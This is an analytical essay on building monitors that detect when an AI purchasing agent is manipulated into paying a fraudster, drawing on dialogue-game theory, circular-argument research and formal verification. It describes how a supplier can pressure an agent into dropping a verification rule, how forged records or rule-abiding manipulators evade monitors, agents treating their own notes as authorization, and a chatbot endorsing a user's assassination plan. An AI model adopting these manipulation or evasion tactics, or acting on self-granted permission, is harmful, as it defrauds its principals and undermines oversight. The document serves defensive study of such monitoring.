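### Doubting a claim after using it

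The agent makes its error over several days, during which it changes its mind about the message. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, analysed a similar sequence in a dialogue game by the philosopher Charles Hamblin. Two players, White and Black, each have a commitment store, a record of what they have asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. In a simple circle, White asks why A is true, and Black answers that B is true and implies A. White then asks why B is true, and Black answers that A is true and implies B.

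Hamblin had two rules to prevent this. A player may ask "why?" only about a statement that the other player accepts and the questioner does not. The answer must use only statements that both players already accept. So Black can cite B only if White accepts it, and White then may not ask why B is true, which stops the circle at its first step.

Woods and Walton then found a way around the rules. White accepts A because of B. Later White begins to doubt B, withdraws it and asks why it is true. Black cites A, which White still accepts, so White accepts B again. The rules allow every move, but A and B now have no support except each other.

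Woods and Walton think that whether this is a fault depends on whether the system is *cumulative*, meaning that once a statement is established, it stays established. In a cumulative system the sequence is plainly circular, but where players may withdraw statements, White could be changing his mind. Walton later argued that the sequence is not fallacious, because withdrawing B cancels the original argument for A and leaves Black free to use A in defence of B.

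That verdict is too lenient for an agent with a memory. With F for A and M for B, the sequence describes what the purchasing agent did over the week. It accepted the confirmation because of the message, came to doubt the message, and then trusted the message again because of the confirmation. It should have given up the confirmation when it began to doubt the message. Woods and Walton consider this answer too, but note that White might have had other grounds for A, or found some since. A game that records only what each player accepts can't show whether White did. Provenance records show what each claim rests on, so when the agent doubts a source, a program can withdraw every stored claim that rests on that source alone.

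Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, tried to solve the problem with a different rule. His game, DC, lets players withdraw statements, but a player may not answer a challenge with a statement that the challenger has also challenged. Once the agent has asked why it should believe the message, the message can't be used as evidence for the confirmation. This helps only if the agent also asks why it should believe the confirmation, which it never does on Thursday.

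Mackenzie's rule can also block good arguments. *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003) describes two simple programs debating capital punishment under a version of DC, with a third program as referee. One debater challenged the claim that innocent people get killed, received a reason and did not dispute that reason. When the other debater used the claim again several turns later, the referee blocked it as question-begging, because the claim still counted as challenged. Mackenzie later amended the rule to allow a challenged statement if it follows from what the challenger has accepted.

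### Circles that do no harm

If the rules of a formal game have trouble separating bad circular arguments from good ones, a plain search for cycles will do worse. *Going Around in Circles* (2024) proposes a formal system that distinguishes vicious circularity, where an argument relies on an inference step that directly or indirectly supports itself, from benign circularity, where the conclusion merely appears among the premises. Every viciously circular argument also has its conclusion among its premises, but the reverse does not hold.

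In the payment example, the agent infers "finance has confirmed the account" from "the message reports a confirmation". This step relies on the message being genuine, and the agent's only reason to think so is the result of that same step. Objection D attacks this step, so the agent is using the step's result to defend the step. By contrast, an agent might read the confirmation in finance's own system, work through the invoice and end by restating that finance has confirmed the account. Its conclusion is among its premises, but no step supports itself. Language models often repeat themselves, so a monitor that only looks for repeated claims would flag many sound traces.

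Explanations can also be circular. In one of Walton's examples, an economist says that people are leaving a state because taxes are too high, and that taxes are high because the recession has put many people out of work. The departures in turn make the recession worse. The explanation is circular because the causes themselves form a loop, and it may still help the listener understand the situation. An agent managing stock could similarly reason that late deliveries cause rush orders and that rush orders cause late deliveries. To avoid flagging this, a monitor must be able to tell whether the text is meant to prove something or explain it. Walton found that a single passage often mixes the two, and that argumentation theory had no settled way to tell them apart.

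Evidence that agrees can look circular too, because in an argument graph each account supports the other. If two chroniclers independently describe the trial of Socrates and their accounts match, Suber says, we have more reason to believe both. He also cites a US Supreme Court decision that struck down a Texas law barring partners in crime from testifying for one another. Such partners might tell the same story because they colluded, or because it is true.

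The strength of the support in such cases depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005), in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, use probability theory to work out when circular reasoning is good or bad. A small calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the change of account is real, and that a message like the supplier's is four times as likely if the change is real. After reading the message, the agent should put the probability at 80 per cent. If it then counts its own note as a second, independent piece of evidence of the same quality, the probability rises to 94 per cent. Counting the note again raises it to more than 98 per cent. The note does not justify these increases, though a real confirmation from finance would justify one.

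Whether a circular argument is faulty also depends on what the hearer already accepts. Caravello, in *Breaking out of the Circle*, discusses Roy Sorensen's view that an argument can beg the question only against somebody. In one of Sorensen's examples, the premise and the conclusion are the same sentence, which says that at least one argument is typed in black ink. If the argument is itself typed in black ink, its existence proves the conclusion. *Petitio principii and circular argumentation* (2010) goes further, holding that circularity and begging the question are separate features and that no general statement is possible about whether arguments with either feature are defective.

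### Looking for support from outside

A monitor can check whether anything outside the circle supports a claim in it. Walton describes a case in which three sources refer to one another in a circle while a fourth independently supports one of them. The references are circular but don't seem to beg the question.

The check is easy to compute. The program first accepts claims that rest on records the monitor trusts, such as entries in finance's own system. It then adds any claim that the accepted claims sufficiently support, and repeats this until there are no more to add. In the fraudulent case, the program can't accept M before F or F before M, so it accepts neither. In the honest case, it accepts F because of finance's entry, and then M and P because of F.

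The procedure resembles the one for Dung's grounded extension, but his theory handles circles of *attack*. Two arguments that attack each other, like the pair about Nixon, don't become more credible by doing so, and the grounded extension accepts neither. Mutual support makes arguments look more credible, but Dung's framework doesn't record it. If M and F appeared in a graph as separate arguments with no attackers, the solver would accept both in the first round.

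The DF-QuAD rule does count support, but a circle of support can badly distort its results. If M and F both start at 0.5 and support each other, applying the rule repeatedly raises both to 0.75, then 0.875, and on toward 1. The same happens from any starting score above zero. If D, also at 0.5, attacks F, and M supports F but F doesn't support M, F stays at 0.5. Once F supports M as well, F settles at about 0.67 and M at about 0.83. The agent could therefore overcome the decisive objection by citing its own note. A monitor that uses argument strengths should look for circles of support before calculating them.

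### Loops in the text

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) appears from its title to measure the problem directly. It introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that tend to trap language models in endless repetition, with 100 tasks of each of seven types, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. Some models repeat strings of digits, and others repeat whole statements. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, got stuck on 62 per cent of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 with its reasoning switched on got stuck on fewer than 5 per cent.

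This is a different fault from begging the question. Duan and colleagues describe the repeated text as a premise for its own recurrence, but they count any text that keeps recurring, whether or not a claim in it rests on itself. A model in such a loop fails to reach an answer, whereas the purchasing agent goes through its circular argument once, reaches an answer and pays. A repetition detector would not flag the agent's trace, and LoopBench rates don't measure how often agents accept claims that support themselves.

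One of the findings could still help a monitor recognize paraphrases. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal activity and found that before the model repeated itself word for word, it began to cycle through the same groups, with sentences that had much the same meaning. A monitor with access to a model's internals might use similar groupings to suggest which claims match. It would need finer groupings than the study used, since a payment may depend on whether the invoice or the account was confirmed.

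### Claims that gain authority in memory

A study of agents that keep notes gives better evidence. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested whether an agent's memory preserves who has permission to do what. One model kept the notes, and another acted on them without seeing the original history. Although nobody was attacking the system, the notes wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests when the first model updated them piece by piece. When the notes contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0 per cent of trials. With corrected notes, it took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

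Some of the false permissions came from the agent's own activity. Cerruti and colleagues fed a log of the agent's decisions back into its memory and compared this with adding neutral entries. The log led to 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, against 4 in the comparison. An agent can therefore treat a record that it did something as evidence that it is allowed to do it. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, however, while legitimate actions fell by 14.3 points. The cases were synthetic, and the study measured false permissions rather than circular support itself, but it shows claims gaining authority because a model stored them, with no persuader involved.

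The study also tested a provenance filter, which kept a permission only if every source it cited was entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Some false permissions got through because they cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed. Periodically rebuilding the notes from the full history worked better. It cut unauthorised actions without reducing legitimate ones overall, although later updates could introduce new errors. A monitor with the full message log could similarly trace F back to the message instead of trusting the agent's account of its sources.

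### Misses and false alarms

The main weakness of the circularity test is that deception rarely needs circular reasoning. In the original version of the fraud, the agent reasons from a false premise without any circularity. Claudius's customers didn't need circular arguments to get their discounts either. McKeon borrows a case in which the hearer can't follow an argument but gives in to its length and the speaker's charm. The hearer makes no inference from the premises, so a cycle search would find nothing.

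The table compares the two versions of the test, assuming that the monitor matches paraphrases correctly and, except where stated, knows the sources.

| Case | Any circle raises an alarm | Only a circle without outside support raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, agent simply believes the message | miss | miss |
| Fraud, agent uses its note to vouch for the message | caught | caught |
| The same, but the note has no recorded source | miss | miss |
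| Fraud, with a forged letter from finance that the monitor trusts | caught | miss |
| Honest change, finance's own record supports the circle | false alarm | correct silence |
| Explanation of a feedback loop, with each fact on record | false alarm | correct silence |

The fourth row assumes that the agent still reasons in a circle. Asking for outside support removes the false alarms in the last two rows, but it also lets the persuader escape detection by forging a document that appears to provide that support.

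None of these studies measured error rates for a circularity test on agents' traces. The debates that Yuan and colleagues ran give a rough idea, although their figures cover every kind of fault the referee looked for, and the debaters chose their moves at random. The referee caught 11 faults and missed 19 among the 258 moves it permitted. It intervened 35 times, and 24 of those interventions, about two-thirds, were false alarms.

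A plain cycle search on real traces would probably also raise more false alarms than true ones, because restatement, explanation and corroboration are all common in honest work. Flagging only cycles that lack outside support should remove most of the false alarms if the records are good. If the records are poor, the monitor will hold up many legitimate payments, as the source filter did with legitimate actions. In either case, it will probably miss most frauds. The useful alarms would mostly concern agents that rely on their own notes, and some of those agents will have misled themselves without a persuader.

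## The view that broken rules of dialogue give it away

Like the acceptability test, a search for circles fails on the simplest version of the payment fraud, in which the agent reads a false statement and believes it. Both tests cover only the arguments an agent ended up with, not how it got them. The supplier can give the agent a reason to stop insisting on a telephone call by showing that finance has already made it. But the agent may also give way, in the same words, when the supplier only asks again more urgently and offers no new reason.

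On the procedural view, manipulation is a fault in how a persuader obtained a concession. The view owes most to Walton, who came to regard a fallacy as a violation of the norms of a reasoned discussion, according to Hundleby (2024), in *The Douglas Walton Reader*. Walton (1993), *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, gives the example "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" Logic textbooks treat this question as a trick because either answer admits to cheating, but it is fair to ask someone who has just admitted that she used to cheat. Since the wording is the same in both cases, only the history of the exchange can show whether the question is fair. A monitor with the message log can check that history without knowing what anybody was thinking.

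### Commitments on the record

Formal theories keep the dialogue's history in commitment stores, which Hamblin introduced for his dialogue games. A speaker can be committed to a claim he doesn't believe. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of an accused person who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. The claim that he is innocent is in his store, and the court can hold him to everything that follows from it. Walton likewise describes commitment as something we infer from what people say and how they act.

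Games differ in what enters a store. In most, a statement commits only the speaker. In Mackenzie's DC, the game from the last section that bans circular answers, silence implies consent, so a statement also commits the hearer until the hearer challenges it. Under that rule, an agent that reads "finance has confirmed the change" and moves on without comment has accepted the claim. The rule is harsh on people, who ignore much of what they hear, but it may be realistic for an agent, which can later use anything it has read as a premise.

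### When an argument turns into a threat

Whether a move is proper also depends on what the conversation is for. In their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue by their goals. A purchasing agent could take part in any of them.

| Type | Goal | Example with a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | resolve a difference of opinion | whether the new account is genuine |
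| Negotiation | settle a conflict of interest by a deal | a discount for early payment |
| Information seeking | pass on information | where to send a purchase order |
| Deliberation | decide on a course of action | how to clear a backlog of deliveries |
| Inquiry | increase knowledge and agreement | what happened to a missing payment |
| Quarrel | fight with words | who is to blame for a delay |

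Conversations move between these types all the time, often for good reasons. An *illicit shift* is a change of type that works against the goal of the original conversation. Threats are the standard example. In *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy*, Walton (2014) discusses a robot on Mars that threatens to break another robot's antenna unless the other robot digs for a mineral. If the robots are bargaining over who does which job, the threat may be an ordinary tactic, like a union's threat to strike. But if they are trying to repair a short circuit in the little time left before liftoff, and the threat disrupts the repair, Walton would count it as a fallacy.

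A threat can be phrased entirely as advice or warning. In Walton's other example, a gangster advises a shopkeeper to pay protection money because the neighbourhood is dangerous, and mentions that the last person who refused had his store destroyed. A monitor that searched for threatening words would find none. To recognise the threat, it would have to work out that the gangster controls the danger he is describing.

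In the purchasing agent's case, it helps to distinguish a reason for acting from a reason for thinking that a claim is true, a distinction Walton credits to Charles Kielkopf. A supplier's threat to stop deliveries unless it receives the money today gives the agent a reason to pay quickly, but no evidence about who owns the new account. So a monitor should flag a threat only when the agent relies on it to settle a question of fact.

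The types of dialogue can be hard to tell apart. Van Laar and Krabbe (2019), in *Pressure and Argumentation in Public Controversies*, examine how negotiation and persuasion can intertwine, and when pressure helps people reach reasonable outcomes. Casey (2020), in *The Persuasive Force of the Ad Baculum*, objects that the dialogue-shift account doesn't explain why threats persuade anyone. He argues that the real target is a later audience, which sees someone adopt a position and takes this as a sign of good evidence. An agent with a memory is its own later audience. If a supplier pressures it into noting that the account is verified, anyone who reads the note next week, including the agent, will see that the account was marked as verified but not that the supplier applied pressure.

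### Prakken's protocol

Detecting a broken rule requires a list of rules. Prakken reviews several systems for persuasion dialogues and sets out one of his own. It has a proponent, who makes the first claim, and an opponent, who doubts it. Every move after the first replies to an earlier move by the other side, either attacking it or surrendering to it. In the table, *p* and *q* stand for any statements.

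| Move | Permitted attacks on it | Permitted surrenders to it | Speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | why *p* | concede *p* | adds *p* |
| why *p* | *p* since *q* | retract *p* | no change |
| *p* since *q* | why *q*, or a counterargument that defeats it | concede *q*, or concede *p* | adds *p* and *q* |
| concede *p* | none | none | adds *p* |
| retract *p* | none | none | removes *p* |

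At any point, a program can compute whether the first claim stands. A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it or if all the attacks on it are *out*. Otherwise it is out. Unanswered moves are therefore in, and the program works backwards from those moves. The proponent is ahead while the first claim is in, and otherwise the opponent is. One version of the protocol also requires relevance, meaning that a move must target an earlier move whose defeat would put the speaker ahead.

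The calculation resembles the one for the grounded extension, except that a bare "why" counts as an attack. This helps a monitor because the agent only has to ask how the supplier knows, whereas under the acceptability test it had to think of objection D, that only the supplier's own message reports the confirmation.

### Dropping the telephone rule

Suppose the supplier's message doesn't mention finance, and the agent gives up the telephone rule under pressure. In the table, *rule* stands for the requirement to call, *no call* for the fact that nobody has called, and *pay* for the claim that the agent should pay into the new account.

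| Turn | What happens | Move | Change in commitments | First claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier asks for payment into the new account | claim *pay* | supplier adds *pay* | in |
| 2 | Agent asks for a reason | why *pay* | none | out |
| 3 | Supplier explains that it has changed banks | *pay* since *new bank* | supplier adds *new bank* | in |
| 4 | Agent objects that the change needs a call and nobody has called | *not pay* since *rule* and *no call* | agent adds *not pay*, *rule*, *no call* | out |
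| 5 | Supplier adds that payment is due today | *pay* since *due today* | supplier adds *due today* | in |
| 6 | Agent asks why, as the invoice gives a later date | why *due today* | none | out |
| 7 | Supplier repeats its request and marks it urgent | claim *pay* | none | out |
| 8 | Agent gives up the requirement of a call | retract *rule* | agent removes *rule* | out |
| 9 | Agent agrees to pay | concede *pay* | agent adds *pay* | in |

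Turn 5 puts the supplier back in the lead because it gives a new answer to the question in turn 2, and the agent has not yet attacked that answer. The agent could repeat its objection about the call, but it asks about the deadline instead, and that question is enough to regain the lead.

The moves in turns 7 and 8 then break the protocol. The repeated claim in turn 7 isn't a permitted reply to anything. The retraction in turn 8 isn't permitted either, because a player may retract only in reply to a "why", and the supplier never asked why the rule was needed. The concession in turn 9 is legal. The agent has now surrendered to the first claim, which makes that claim "in", so the supplier has won without answering the agent's last question.

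At the end, the agent's store contains *not pay*, *no call* and *pay*, because the agent conceded the payment without withdrawing its earlier conclusion. A monitor that inspected only the final store would find this contradiction but not its cause, since the same contradiction could remain if a record of the call had convinced the agent. The monitor has to compare the store with earlier versions to notice that the rule is gone.

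A slightly cleverer supplier could avoid both breaches. In turn 7 it could ask why the agent needs a call, which is a permitted and relevant attack on the agent's objection. The agent could then retract its rule and still be within the protocol. The protocol regulates what a player may say next but doesn't require anyone to defend a good position, so a monitor that checked only for illegal moves would miss fraudsters who made only legal ones.

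### What a monitor could flag

The example suggests some signs stricter than the protocol. The simplest is that the agent withdraws a commitment nobody has argued against. This sign flags turn 8 whether or not the supplier asks "why" first. It also fits Claudius's return to discount codes, and it doesn't flag the onion contract, where a member of staff cited a law. But people should withdraw claims they can't support. If the agent had invented the telephone rule, it should give the rule up when asked only "why".

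In Prakken's general framework, a dialogue can have a *context*, a fixed body of knowledge that the players must respect and cannot dispute, such as the relevant laws in a legal case. If a company put its telephone rule there, the agent couldn't withdraw it even if the supplier asked, but could still drop its own guesses. For rules outside the context, Prakken mentions a third party who can reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever challenges a statement has to argue against it. A monitor could be that third party.

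A monitor could also flag a concession that the agent makes before one of its own questions has been answered, as happens in turn 9. Protocols differ on how soon a question must be answered. Walton and Krabbe's system for "permissive" persuasion requires each turn to deal with every challenge in the previous one, so the supplier would have had to defend its deadline in turn 7 or withdraw it. Prakken's system allows players to postpone replies, sometimes indefinitely, because another line of argument may make the answer unnecessary. If the supplier had produced a valid record of a telephone call, it would no longer matter why the payment was due today.

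To separate harmless open questions from serious ones, the monitor can compute the standing of the first claim twice, once as Prakken defines it and once ignoring all surrenders. In the example, the claim is in at turn 9 under his definition but out if the monitor ignores the agent's concession, because nothing else in the exchange supports it. With a valid record of the call, the claim would be in under both computations, and the monitor would not raise an alert.

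Another sign is a change in the type of dialogue just before a concession. If the supplier had threatened in turn 7 to stop deliveries, the conversation would have moved from whether the account was genuine to the consequences of refusing. This sign is the hardest of these to detect automatically, because negotiation is a normal part of a purchasing agent's work and the monitor must decide what the conversation was about at each point.

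Rewarding questions also has a drawback. An agent can ask "why" about every premise, then about every premise offered in support of it, and never pay anyone. Prakken calls this filibustering. One remedy he suggests is a context, a set of facts that both sides must accept, so that a chain of questions can end at one of them. In a company, such a fact would be something like an entry in finance's own system.

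### Questions that somebody should have asked

The flag for unanswered questions works only if the agent asks some. The standard lists of questions for familiar patterns of reasoning can supply the ones it missed. Theorists call the patterns *argumentation schemes* and the questions *critical questions*. In an argument from expert opinion, an expert in some field states something within that field, so it is presumably true. Suppose the supplier writes that its bank's fraud team has checked the new account and considers a call unnecessary. Walton's six questions for this scheme would then apply as follows:

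- **Expertise:** Does the fraud team exist, and how much does it know?
- **Field:** Does its knowledge of bank fraud extend to this company's payment rules?
- **Opinion:** What exactly did it say, given that the agent has only the supplier's paraphrase?
- **Trustworthiness:** Is the team reliable, or does it stand to gain?
- **Consistency:** Do other experts, such as the company's own finance department, agree?
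- **Evidence:** What did the team check?

A monitor that recognised the scheme could flag a concession when none of these questions has a recorded answer, even if the agent never asked them.

*Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) tested whether critical questions improve the reasoning of language models. It used eight general questions derived from Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which data support a claim through a warrant, the principle that justifies the step. The questions include whether the premises rest on evidence or accepted facts and whether the conclusion follows from them. A model first writes a plan of its reasoning without answering the problem. It then answers the eight questions about the plan. If at least seven answers are yes, it follows the plan and answers the problem. Otherwise it starts again. After five failures, five yes answers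 are enough, and after ten attempts the model goes ahead regardless.

The team gave five models from 2024 40 problems, half in reasoning and half in mathematics, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. With the questions, scores were about 5 per cent higher on average than with either plain answers or ordinary step-by-step prompting. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from 8.75 to 9.65 in mathematics. One small model did better on the reasoning problems with step-by-step prompting alone. To isolate the effect of the questions, the team had two of the models write a plan and follow it without any questioning. That produced a little under half of the total gain, so both the planning and the questions contributed.

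None of this tested for manipulation, and the pass mark would suit that purpose poorly. An argument needs a yes on only seven of the eight questions, so it can pass if its only fault is a premise without evidence. The purchasing agent's reasoning in the original fraud has exactly that fault. The model also marks its own plan, so an agent that already believes the supplier may well answer yes to all eight questions. Castagna and colleagues found that the method makes a correct answer more likely when the model could already produce it, but saw no sign that it yields answers the model would otherwise never give.

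A separate model could ask the questions instead. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) tested 11 models on this task in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, using about 5,000 questions that people had annotated, and found that the models had difficulty with it. The winning entry in a competition the same year used one small open model to propose questions and another to select the most relevant (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*). A monitor could divide the work in the same way, although the competition concerned contributions to debates rather than payment requests. Selection matters because asking every conceivable question about every message would halt the agent's work.

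### Checking a whole dialogue with logic

In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) propose replacing separate flags with a single logical check. A verifier questions the agent directly or watches its conversation with a person, and translates what the participants assert into a logical theory. It then combines this theory with two others, one containing the dialogue's rules and one containing properties the agent's behaviour must have. Verification fails if the three together imply a contradiction.

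In their illustration, an agent asserts that *p* leads to *q*, and then that *q* leads to *r*. If a required property is that *r* must not follow from *p*, the theories contradict each other. The payment fraud fits this pattern if *p* is the supplier's message, *q* is the claim that finance has confirmed the change, and *r* is the payment. The required property would be that a payment must not follow from a supplier's message, and the agent's reasoning would violate it.

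In the honest case, the result depends heavily on how the property is worded. Even if the agent cites both the message and finance's own record, the payment still follows from the message, because in ordinary logic an additional premise never cancels a conclusion. The check therefore still fails. The property would have to forbid only payments that rest on the message alone, which is harder to express. Nieves and colleagues acknowledge that a contradiction may mean that someone broke the rules, that the agent contradicted itself or violated a required property, or that whoever wrote the property made it too strict.

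The proposal also has trouble with changes of mind. Its basic moves are opening a topic, asserting an argument and closing. It has no move for retraction, so everything the agent asserted remains in the theory. If the agent argues against paying and later argues for it, the two arguments can produce a contradiction, even if the agent learned something in between that justified the change. Adding Prakken's moves would help, and Nieves and colleagues call for richer models of the state of a dialogue.

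Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It names reliably translating noisy conversation into formal dialogue states as a key open challenge. The same difficulty affects every flag in this section. For example, if the agent writes that it will skip the call "this once", that could mean it has withdrawn the rule or only made an exception to it, and a commitment store has to record one or the other.

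### Traces without a second speaker

One objection is that a reasoning trace isn't a dialogue. It has a single author, who raises the doubts, answers them and decides when the answers are good enough. Rules for fair exchange between two parties therefore don't seem to apply to it.

The monitor can often apply the rules of dialogue to the messages rather than the trace, since the messages have two parties. The trace then adds moves that the agent never sent. In the telephone example, the agent might pay after turn 7 without comment, and only its trace would show that it had given up the rule. Nieves and colleagues also allow "self-reflective" dialogues with one participant, though they are mainly concerned with conversations between two. It is reasonable to treat a trace this way when it contains recognisable questions and replies, but an agent trying to finish its task will challenge itself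 leniently. The objection still mostly holds when the persuader is a web page, which makes one move and can't be questioned.

A related objection is that language models keep no commitment store. Nieves and colleagues point out that older agent designs represented beliefs and intentions explicitly, whereas a language model has no such record for a verifier to consult. The reply to this objection is stronger. Walton's theory reconstructs commitments from what a speaker says and does, not from what is in the speaker's head, so the monitor can keep the store itself. Walton also includes *dark-side* commitments, which nobody has stated and which a person may not be aware of holding. These could cover a company policy that the agent has always followed but never mentioned. Prakken leaves them out of his formal treatment because they are hard to model computationally.

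### The manipulator who follows the rules

The most damaging objection is that a patient manipulator doesn't need to break any rules. In the original fraud, the supplier asks for payment and gives the reason that finance has confirmed the change. The agent has no objection and pays. Every move is legal, no question is open, the agent has withdrawn nothing, and the first claim is in even if we ignore the concession. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken lists participants' ability to lie among the drawbacks of his protocol.

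Some protocols forbid players from asserting anything they can't support with an argument from their own beliefs. A monitor can't enforce such a rule because it can't see the supplier's beliefs. Definitions of manipulation that refer to beliefs and intent have the same problem.

One of these stricter protocols, by Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud, even makes manipulation easier. Each player reasons from its own beliefs and whatever the other player has claimed. Suppose White's only reason for *p* is *q*, and Black believes that *q* is false. White claims *p* without giving a reason. Black has no argument against *p* itself and can now argue "*p*, therefore *p*" from White's claim, so the rules oblige Black to concede. If White had been required to give its reason first, Black could have objected to *q*. An AI agent that treats incoming messages as knowledge is in the same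 position as Black. Prakken suggests that players should rely only on their own beliefs and commitments, or consider how reliable the source is.

A manipulator can also work by asking questions, asserting almost nothing. Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* analyses exchanges in which one party leads the other from a claim to its apparent consequences. In one example, somebody predicts a tax cut. He then agrees that a tax cut would produce a budget deficit, that a deficit would bring a fine from Brussels, and that the fine would leave no money for a tax cut. He has now contradicted himself, while the questioner has claimed only that each step follows from what he had already said. A fraudster might similarly get an agent to agree that it trusts invoices from a particular address, then that it trusts messages from that address, and then that a change of account is just another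 message.

The agent can escape by attacking one of the steps. It could object, for example, that trusting an address for invoices is no reason to trust it for new bank details, because a wrong invoice is easier to correct than a payment to a thief. A monitor could look for dialogues in which the agent has conceded a lot and its questioner has asserted nothing, but this would also flag honest auditors, who question people in the same way. Prakken notes that such cross-examination doesn't fit his protocol, because the questioner conceals where the questions are leading.

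Defenders of the procedural view can claim that rules of dialogue make lying harder, even if the rules don't detect lies. Each time the agent asks "why", the supplier must withdraw its claim or support it with another statement, which goes on the record. If the agent asks who in finance confirmed the change, and when, a fraudster has to give a name and a date, which the monitor can check against finance's records. A fraudster who has read the company's emails may know a plausible name, but the date is riskier because that person may have been on holiday then.

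## The view that manipulation is hidden intent, and can be defined formally

A manipulator who follows every rule of dialogue still differs from an honest speaker in what he wants and what he hides. Recent definitions of manipulation by AI systems are often based on this difference. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts a stated intent, such as helping, with a hidden one, such as selling an upgrade. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the manipulator must deliberately circumvent or weaken the target's capacity to reason.

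Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, try to turn such a definition into logic that a program could check. They target manipulation itself rather than the faulty reasoning that may accompany it, and they include manipulators who never say anything false.

### Attaching beliefs to a graph

The framework begins with a graph of arguments that attack or support one another, each with a starting score. The DF-QuAD rule applies to graphs of this kind. The framework gives each of the two parties a set of beliefs. A party can believe or disbelieve an argument, and can do the same with the claim that one argument attacks or supports another. Each belief has a time, and can be about what the other party believes.

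Having no view on an argument is different from disbelieving it, which allows for three kinds of assertion:

- A speaker is *truthful* about an argument if he believes it.
- He *lies* if he disbelieves it.
- He *bluffs* if he neither believes nor disbelieves it.

A fraudster who writes that finance has confirmed the new account is lying if he believes they have not, and bluffing if he has no belief either way. A clerk who sincerely passes on a false report is truthful.

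Two axioms describe how beliefs change. Under the attack axiom, if a party believes *p*, believes that *p* attacks *q*, and does not believe that anything supports *q*, then it disbelieves *q* at the next step. Under the support axiom, if a party believes *p*, believes that *p* supports *q*, and does not believe that anything attacks *q*, then it believes *q* at the next step. All other beliefs stay the same.

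When a party sees both an attack on *q* and a support for it, neither axiom applies and the party keeps its old view. Suppose the purchasing agent already believes it should pay, and a matching order supports paying. Then the objection that nobody has telephoned cannot change the agent's mind, however strong it is. So the axioms don't describe a careful agent, though they may describe a gullible one quite well.

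A dialogue counts as successful manipulation if three conditions hold for some argument:

- **Belief change:** The argument's strength, calculated from the target's beliefs, crosses a threshold, either from below to above or the reverse.
- **Intent:** The manipulator believes beforehand that the target will come to believe the argument.
- **Concealment:** The manipulator uses another argument that bears on the first one only through a chain. The target believes each link in the chain but does not believe that the two ends are directly connected.

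### The chatbot that praised an assassin

The worked example comes from a criminal case. On 25 December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had been confiding in Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. In the excerpt Brännström and colleagues use, he writes that he thinks his purpose is to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot calls this very wise. When he asks why, it replies that he is very well trained.

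In the graph, the praise supports his purpose, his question attacks the praise, and the chatbot's answer attacks his question. Every argument starts at 0.3, which is also the threshold for belief. The extended abstract gives the resulting strengths of his belief in his purpose but doesn't name a function for calculating them. The table compares the abstract's figures with those DF-QuAD gives for the same graph.

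| Point in the exchange | Published strength | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| He states his purpose | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chatbot praises it | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| He asks why | 0.8 | 0.447 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.4 | 0.466 |
| Both close the topic | 0.8 | 0.466 |

Under DF-QuAD, the praise raises his belief from 0.3 to 0.51 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). His question lowers the strength of the praise to 0.21, which lowers his belief to 0.447. The chatbot's answer weakens the question, which raises the strength of the praise to 0.237 and his belief to 0.466.

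The published figures seem to come from a different function. A conference poster by the same team, *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction* (2025), gives an example in which supports add their strength, attacks subtract theirs, and each belief becomes an extra argument. That function reproduces all five figures if each belief has a score of 0.1, no strength can fall below zero, and a new attack or support takes effect one step late. In the third row, for instance, the praise has a strength of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and his purpose has a strength of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8.

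Whether he counts as having changed his mind depends on the choice of function. In the published figures, his belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and crosses the threshold. Under DF-QuAD, it starts exactly at the threshold and then stays above it, so it never crosses from below. The result depends just as much on the threshold. DF-QuAD gives three changes of mind in four lines of conversation if the threshold is 0.45, and none if it is 0.6.

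The paper's final verdict of successful manipulation concerns the praise, which he accepts, doubts after asking his question, and accepts again after the chatbot's answer. Under DF-QuAD, however, the praise ends at 0.237, below the threshold. Adding his beliefs as arguments with a score of 0.1 raises it only to about 0.28, so he would end the conversation without believing the praise.

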